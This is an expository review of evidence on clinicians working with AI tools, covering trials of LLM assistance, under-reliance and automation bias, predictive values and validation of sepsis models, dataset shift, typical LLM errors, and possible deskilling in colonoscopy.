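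Assisted physicians also trailed an AI when planning treatment, a task that may have several reasonable answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians write plans for difficult cases. Specialists had drawn up requirements for each case, and a score out of 100 measured how fully a plan met them. Physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with a reference search tool and 66.3 with an AI system called MCE. The search tool, which drew on the same knowledge base as MCE, produced about 60% of the gain seen with MCE.

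MCE's own plans scored 19 points higher than the average MCE-assisted physician's plan for the same case. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since an experienced physician may leave out steps that seem obvious. However, MCE's plans were shorter. Nobody followed patients to see whether higher-scoring plans led to better treatment.

AI can also save clinicians time without making them more accurate. MedPage Today (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians who used it on rheumatology cases were about as accurate as those who did not, but finished faster. But in the Spanish simulation, consultations with AI took 10.7% longer.

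### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support the claim that AI helps clinicians on average. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports one covering 15 studies and 498 physicians, in which LLM assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted physician would score higher than about 58% of unassisted ones.

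Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI CONSILIUM* that two meta-analyses from 2026 also found that clinicians with an LLM outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The risk of publication bias was substantial. Studies that found no benefit may be missing from the literature, in which case the true benefit is smaller.

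Research from many fields suggests that a person working with AI usually does worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52) below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

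An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, helps to explain this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is roughly what the break-even condition predicts, because people can improve on a mediocre tool fairly easily but have to choose their overrides extremely well to improve on a very good one.

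Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard. Researchers identify which one did better after seeing the results, so its score may include some luck, while a hospital has to choose in advance. Many of the experiments also had nothing to do with medicine. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that adding a clinician makes an accurate system more accurate.

According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* in August 2026 that it was "unsettling" but probable that AI alone may soon provide better care at five basic cognitive tasks than physicians or "physician-controlled hybrids". This is a forecast, and trials with patients are still scarce. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective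 randomised trials using real patient data.

### A trial with real patients

The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues is one of the few large tests of whether giving clinicians an LLM helps their patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' electronic record either with advice from GPT-4o (52 officers) or without it (51). The advice appeared automatically as officers wrote their notes, and they were free to ignore it.

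The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

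This can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics with different failure rates. In an invented example with two clinics, the AI reduces failures by a fifth in each:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with low-risk patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with high-risk patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

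The AI looks harmful overall because most of its patients attended the high-risk clinic. The Kenyan groups were similarly uneven. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The researchers randomised clinical officers, not patients, so a few busy officers could easily create such gaps. This imbalance is a likely reason for the change in direction, though differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

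The adjusted estimate is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups and was the planned main analysis. But it does not show that the AI prevented treatment failures, since the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

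The tool had a clearer effect on what clinicians wrote. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and were more likely to rate the diagnosis as appropriate when the clinical officer had access to the AI (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). Results were similar for the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The researchers found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or antimalarials, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

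After adjustment, patients in the AI group each spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, a modest saving that exceeded the $0.04 LLM cost per consultation. The $0.04 excludes the other costs of running the system.

The trial cannot show whether clinical officers improved on the AI's decisions, because no patients received care from the AI alone. GPT-4o also depended on the officers to examine patients and record what they found. Stronger models have appeared since 2025, so the result may understate what such a tool could now achieve.

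### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The same trial provides some of the best evidence of under-reliance in ordinary care. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases that had set off a red alert, the tool's most serious warning. The advice was safe or mostly safe in 91.8% of these cases, but the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

It would be easy to conclude from the last figure that clinicians rejected good advice in seven cases out of ten. The paper's flow chart shows that this is wrong:

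| Clinician's response to the advice | Cases | Experts judged it justified | Experts judged it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In about two thirds of the unjustified responses (487 of 716), the clinician had followed some of the advice. This group could include a clinician who accepted a new diagnosis but did not order the recommended test. Outright rejection of the advice was less common.

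An unjustified response did not necessarily harm the patient, either. The whole AI group had only 102 treatment failures, so most of the 716 responses cannot have led to one. Clinicians may also have had good reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. The 71.6% does not apply to consultations in general, because red alerts appeared only when the AI had found a serious problem.

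The flow chart also gives some indication of how well clinicians told good advice from bad. They did not follow 17 of the 42 recommendations that experts rated unsafe or inappropriate to some degree (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 rated safe or mostly safe (22%). This is somewhat better than chance, though 42 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Because good advice was much more common, they still rejected about 12 sound recommendations for every unsafe one. Rejecting sound advice does not always lead to a bad decision, since the clinician's own plan may also be adequate, but a modest ability to spot bad advice is not enough when most advice is good.

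Physicians in other studies have also held on to their own wrong answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it with AI assistance in only 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the physician. Some of the uncorrected cases may not be under-reliance, because the AI's advice may also have been wrong.

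Telling clinicians to follow every alert would also have a downside. If the Kenyan clinical officers had followed all the advice in the 1,000 cases, they would have fully adopted 738 more recommendations that experts considered safe or mostly safe, and 33 more that were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That would probably be worthwhile if the 33 were minor mistakes, but a few dangerous prescriptions among them could outweigh hundreds of small improvements.

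## What must a clinician know about a system's limits?

A clinician supervising an AI system has to pick out a few wrong answers from many right ones, and the experiments suggest that most clinicians do this only moderately well. Knowing a tool's limits should help, because clinicians can then tell which outputs to doubt. They need to know what the tool is for, what a result means for this patient, where researchers have tested the model, and what has changed since. If the tool is an LLM, they also need to know what errors it tends to make. A clinician can judge some of this at the bedside, but the rest shows up only in data from thousands of patients.

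### What the tool is for

A correct result can mislead someone who takes it as the answer to a different question. Five incident reports describe people who felt reassured by a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack. In each case, the monitor had recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and reported a "normal sinus rhythm".

The monitor was built to detect several heart rhythm disorders. In a heart attack, a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of blood, but the heart may keep a normal rhythm, so the results may have been accurate. One user with a completely blocked artery delayed going to hospital because of the result, while another called an ambulance anyway. The labelling stated that the device does not detect heart attacks, but someone with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean that their heart was fine.

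Doctors can misunderstand what their own tools detect. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA warned clinicians about software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. The software moves suspicious scans up the queue so that a specialist reads them sooner. It cannot rule out a blockage, and some products were not designed to check every artery. A doctor who assumes that an unflagged scan shows no blockage could miss a stroke. The FDA wrote the letter because information from hospitals suggested that some clinicians did not know about these limits, but it gave no count of patients harmed.

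Clinicians also need to follow the whole recommendation. In another incident report, a dosing program recommended insulin and carbohydrate, but the user gave the patient only the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

A score's name can also obscure what the model predicts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Spending may be low for people who have trouble getting care, even when they are very sick. A clinician who was told only that the score measured "need" would have no reason to suspect this problem.

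Intended use is the easiest limit to learn, because the developer has to write it down. Before relying on a tool, a clinician should know what question it answers, for which patients, and what a negative result means.

### What a result means for this patient

The same result can be strong evidence in one clinic and weak evidence in another. Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people.

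If 1% of them have the disease, the tool flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. If 20% have the disease, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 who have it and 800 of the 8,000 who don't, so 69.2% of its flags are correct. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

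Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, also changes the meaning of a clear result:

| Prevalence | Flagged patients who have the disease | Cleared patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69.2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

A doctor who learned to trust this tool's flags in a specialist clinic would trust them far too much in a screening programme. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and be reassured by a negative result when the patient probably has the disease.

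Clinicians can make the same adjustment for one patient using odds. A positive result from this tool multiplies the odds of disease by nine, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (0.9/0.1). If the clinician thought beforehand that the chance of disease was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance.

This works only if the first estimate rests on evidence that the tool has not used. If an endocrinologist suspects thyroid cancer because of an irregular margin, and the software's result is based on the same margin, multiplying the odds counts that margin twice.

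A sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals shows how much prevalence matters. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released the second version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

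| | MetroHealth, Cleveland | Oregon Health & Science University |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Specificity | 96% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 26% |

The model raised proportionally fewer false alarms in Cleveland, yet an alert there was less likely to be right, because sepsis was rarer.

The clinician also needs to know the period a prediction covers. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In Oregon, 26% of the scores above the threshold belonged to patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% belonged to patients who developed it within the next four hours. An alert with those figures is a reason to watch a patient closely, but a poor reason to start treatment without an examination.

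### Where researchers have tested the model

The calculations above assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, but both often vary. Researchers commonly summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC only measures ranking, it does not show how many alerts will be false.

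Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (some accounts put the lower end at 0.73). In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model alerted in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. By the study's counts, about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

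Many of those alerts probably came too late to be useful. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. The model's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

The gap between 0.63 and the company's figures may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than a miscalculation by either side. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but said the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A clinician who sees a high AUC should therefore ask what counted as a case.

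Michigan's poor result was not unusual. The meta-analysis pooled results from more than 920,000 patients and put the first version's AUC at 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

The second version of the Epic sepsis model is much better than the first. In the 2026 test by Wong and colleagues, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same health systems. It would be unfair to judge the second version by the 2021 result. But Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, so a clinician needs to know which one their hospital has.

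Even the better model's scores do not mean the same thing at every hospital. The cutoff score for catching 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moved between them and kept the same idea of a "high" score could seriously misjudge patients.

### How a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

In a study of chest X-rays, models trained to detect pneumonia partly learned to recognise where an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained research models on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the models on new images from both and from a hospital network in Indiana.

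The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so a model could do well just by telling the two sources apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

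The networks had many clues to an image's source. One network trained to identify the source was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used many parts of each image, including the small metal markers that technicians place to show left and right.

Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in prevalence caused the problem by building training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on familiar sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on familiar sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the model was using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

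The study's models did clearly better on familiar sources in three of five comparisons, so some accounts overstate the result when they say a model worked on them and failed everywhere else. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. The models were built for research and never sold. But a radiologist viewing one image at a time would have found the shortcut nearly impossible to spot.

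Patients can differ from the training data in more obvious ways. Toma and Yusupov (2026) note in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that software trained on wrist X-rays from people of mixed ages can fail badly on children, whose bones have growth plates. A clinician can spot this mismatch if the label states which ages the developer tested.

Regulatory clearance does not show that a tool will work locally. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product but not a prospective test of clinical effectiveness, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

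### What has changed since the test

A model that worked last year may not work now. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now meets. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, group its causes into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour. For example:

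- A laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that heart damage releases. A detectable level no longer means what it meant when the developer built the model.
- A city hospital takes over rural practices, and its patients change.
- Doctors prescribe more statins, which lower cholesterol, so a model trained on untreated patients overestimates the risk of heart disease.
- A celebrity's diagnosis brings in people with mild symptoms or none.

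The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the excess alerts to dataset shift, because COVID-19 had made fever a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts per day rose by only 43%, from 953 to 1,363, because the hospitals had about a third fewer patients.

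The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even an accurate model would have flagged more of them. The nurses' workload had grown, but this does not prove that the model had become less accurate.

Slower changes are harder to notice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value declined over time. If a tool's positive predictive value fell from 20% to 15%, a doctor who saw 20 alerts a month would see three correct ones instead of four, and would probably put this down to chance. A hospital that logged 2,000 alerts would see 300 correct ones instead of 400, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance.

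Software updates can change a system's limits. In a 2026 analysis of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology, also cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% had received updates. An update can fix a fault, as when Koios DS began applying the rule that cystic thyroid nodules are benign. It can also make a clinician's experience out of date. Someone who had learned to discount the old version's warnings about cysts might wrongly discount the new version's too. The 44.9% figure does not show how many updates affected accuracy, so clinicians need a short explanation of what each one changed.

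### How language models go wrong

Most image tools and risk scores give a fixed kind of answer, so researchers can count how often that answer is wrong. An LLM writes free text about almost anything, and its errors are more varied.

An LLM builds its text from words that are likely to follow one another, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpreted a head CT scan. The patient had had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off the blood supply, but one model reported bleeding, on the wrong side of the brain. Confusing the two conditions could be disastrous, because drugs that dissolve clots can make bleeding worse. The test used only one scan, and newer models have since replaced these five, so it doesn't show how common such errors are now.

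An LLM can also build on someone else's mistake. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research from 2025 in which made-up clinical details in a prompt substantially altered models' answers. If a referral letter wrongly lists an allergy, the model's treatment plan may be logical and still wrong. Clinicians can check for such errors by tracing any statement that would change treatment back to the patient, the original record or a guideline. Giving the model a curated set of documents can reduce false statements but does not remove the need for this check.

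An LLM's summary can mislead by leaving out an important fact, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, it might describe a thyroid nodule accurately but omit the patient's childhood radiation treatment, which would make a doctor more inclined to biopsy the nodule. Rereading the summary will not reveal the omission, so it is better for clinicians to decide which facts would change their plan before they read it, and then look for those facts.

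Omissions also matter in lists of possible diagnoses. Toma and Yusupov report that LLMs have done better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities when information is incomplete. This suggests that clinicians need to be more cautious early in a consultation, before they have examination and test results.

A model's stated confidence can be misleading. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% certain are correct, but a clinician cannot check this from one answer. When an LLM writes that it is "90% certain", it generates that phrase the same way as the rest of its text. Clinicians should not treat it as a probability unless the developer or hospital has compared such statements with the correct answers for similar cases.

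A clinician cannot depend on a model to check its own answers, or on a second model to check them. In the head CT test, each model also graded all five interpretations. The models were biased when grading their own answers and disagreed about what the scan showed. One reported a recent stroke with swelling, while another reported an old stroke with brain shrinkage.

An LLM may also give different answers to the same question, so a few good answers during a trial are weak evidence that it is reliable. A hospital needs to test the version it uses on the task it will use it for. For example, the rate of harmful advice that reviewers found in the Kenyan clinics does not apply to a newer model summarising hospital notes.

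### What only the hospital or developer can know

The failures above call for different kinds of knowledge, and it would be unreasonable to expect one clinician to have all of it.

| Question | What a clinician can judge at the bedside | What the hospital or developer must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool meant for this? | Whether the patient and the question match the label | Which patients, scanners and conditions the developer tested |
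| How likely is this result to be right? | How likely the disease seemed beforehand | The positive predictive value among local patients |
| Does the tool work here? | Whether an output conflicts with the patient's condition | Accuracy across many local patients, and in each group |
| Has something changed? | New tests, forms, treatments or kinds of patient | Trends in alerts and accuracy, and what each update altered |
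| Can I trust this LLM's text? | Whether it agrees with the patient and the record | Rates of false statements and omissions, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy |

Hospitals can check how accurate a tool is locally before anyone relies on it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running it silently at first, with its outputs hidden from clinicians, so that staff can compare those outputs with what happens to patients. They also want clinicians to be able to report concerns easily and to be told what happened as a result. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that each organisation name a person responsible for monitoring.

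According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI. He argues that hospitals should give clinicians who remain in the loop clear and limited roles. Smaller hospitals may also lack the staff for local testing, which would leave that work to clinicians.

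Price is right that a busy doctor cannot investigate a model's training data, but a doctor can check in seconds whether a patient is a child or whether a blood test has come back, if someone has already explained why it matters. The case for limited roles therefore also supports giving clinicians a short, specific account of each tool.

### A one-page summary for one tool

A hospital could fit what clinicians need to know about the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on one page. The example below uses the University of Michigan's results from the 2026 test by Wong and colleagues. It assumes an alert threshold of 14, which caught 60% of cases in the study. The hospital would need to substitute its own threshold.

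| | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates an adult's risk of sepsis in the emergency department or hospital, as a score from 0 to 100 |
| Do not use it to | Rule out sepsis, or start treatment without assessing the patient |
| When there is no reliable score | In the first hour, unless a complete blood count is available. About 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in this gap |
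| Cases it catches | 60% of the remaining cases, or roughly 42% of all cases once the gap is included |
| If it alerts | About 13% of these patients develop sepsis during their stay. For a single score above 14, the chance within four hours is about 2% |
| If it does not alert | About 2% of patients with a usable score still develop sepsis |
| Warning time | For cases it catches, typically about 7 hours before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, but often under 3 |
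| Where it may be weaker | Sepsis that begins in hospital, and patients with complex illnesses |
| Differences between groups | The study found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed sepsis rates |
| What nobody knows yet | Whether this version reduces deaths, and how well it works without adjustment to local data |
| Last checked | November 2024 to March 2025. Check again after an update, a change in laboratory tests or an outbreak |
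| If something seems wrong | Act on the patient's condition, then report the case to the named person responsible for the tool |

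## Can training prepare clinicians to supervise, and does using AI erode their skill?

A doctor can learn a tool's weaknesses from a one-page summary, but still has to notice when the tool is wrong about a particular patient. In trials, doctors trained in AI gained a great deal from using an LLM, but the trials do not show that this training taught them to catch its mistakes. The evidence that using AI erodes clinical skill comes mainly from one disputed study of colonoscopy, and a later trial found no lasting loss.

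### What training has to teach

Supervising an AI tool takes three kinds of ability, and a clinician can have one without the others:

- Knowledge of AI is knowing, for instance, that thyroid software can mistake a cyst for a suspicious nodule. A short course or a good label can teach this.
- Practice in checking outputs builds habits, such as looking for the cyst on the scan before accepting the flag.
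- Clinical skill is being able to recognise a cyst on ultrasound without help, which takes years of seeing patients.

An endocrinologist without the clinical skill to judge a case unaided might know to doubt an AI's flag but could not tell whether it was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never develop the unaided skill they need to recognise its errors. The wound-care experiment by Kücking and colleagues is consistent with this, since participants with a clinical certification in wound care agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations than those without one.

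### The trial of 60 trained physicians

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All 60 physicians first completed a course on AI. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where the study's leader works, the course took 20 hours and covered how to recognise when AI gets things wrong. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists the main topics as using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating output.

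The researchers then randomly assigned half the physicians to use conventional resources with the LLM and the other half to use conventional resources alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded the answers using much the same criteria as the earlier US trial by Goh and colleagues.

Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time per case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

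This is strong evidence that trained physicians benefit from an LLM on written cases. Both groups had taken the course and differed only in access to the LLM, so the result does not show that the training caused the benefit.

Physicians in the US trial had no such course, and access to GPT-4 closed only about an eighth of the gap between unassisted physicians and the model. In Pakistan, access closed about 70% of the gap. But the Pakistan trial used a newer model, and its unassisted doctors scored far lower than those in the US (43% against 74%), which left much more room to improve. Training may explain part of the difference, but how much is unknown.

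LUMS also reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. The study's leader, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. If so, the physicians were adding their own judgment. Some of the 31% is probably due to chance, though, since physicians and the AI both make mistakes and each will do better in some cases.

### Why trained physicians still follow wrong advice

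Physicians with the same amount of AI training did worse when *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested them with planted errors. This is consistent with the large gain in the first trial, because a doctor can gain a lot from an LLM without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Imagine a physician who diagnoses 45% of cases correctly alone. The physician consults an LLM that is right in 85% of cases, and adopts its answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. If the cases that defeat the LLM are no harder for the physician than the rest, the results would be:

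| | Physician alone | Physician with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 45% | 77% |
| Cases where the LLM is right | 45% | 89% |
| Cases where the LLM is wrong | 45% | 9% |

The same physician would gain 32 points in a trial of access to the LLM and show severe automation bias in a trial with errors planted in the LLM's output. A course that mainly taught doctors to get more out of the LLM could increase both the gain and the bias.

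Some evidence suggests that trainees can reject large errors. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, showed eight radiology residents examples of an AI's output, then had them score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, some with the AI and some without. AI reduced their errors overall, and they generally resisted its suggestions when these were off by more than 2 points on an 18-point scale, the limit experts had set for an acceptable error. But the study was small and had no untrained group, and an error in a visual score is easier to check than a wrong diagnosis.

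To find out whether training helps clinicians catch errors, researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to receive training or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. They would also have to count how often each group rejected right answers, because a course that made clinicians suspicious of everything would reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

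Even a well-trained supervisor could become worse at the job by using AI. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on a tool, and colonoscopy is a good procedure in which to study it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can raise this rate by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

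Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether a colonoscopy was done with or without AI. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

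| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The fall of 6 percentage points in the detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often men, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The other changes in the table could easily be due to chance.

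The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers could not check whether doctors looked less carefully because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

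The colonoscopies done with AI in the same months strengthen this doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. The same device had raised detection by about 20% in a randomised trial, so the rate with AI should have gone up if nothing else had changed. Patients or working conditions may have changed in a way that lowered detection with and without AI, or the doctors may have become less watchful in general.

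The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the change among the men could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

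### Replies and a later trial

Critics have also pointed out that detection of advanced adenomas did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the published objections and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds because advanced adenomas are often larger, so a doctor whose attention had slipped might still see them while missing small ones.

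van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, accept the finding but interpret it differently. They call it "skill reallocation": when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let clinicians lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

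One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

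| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection changed clearly between the first and last phases. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69) is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

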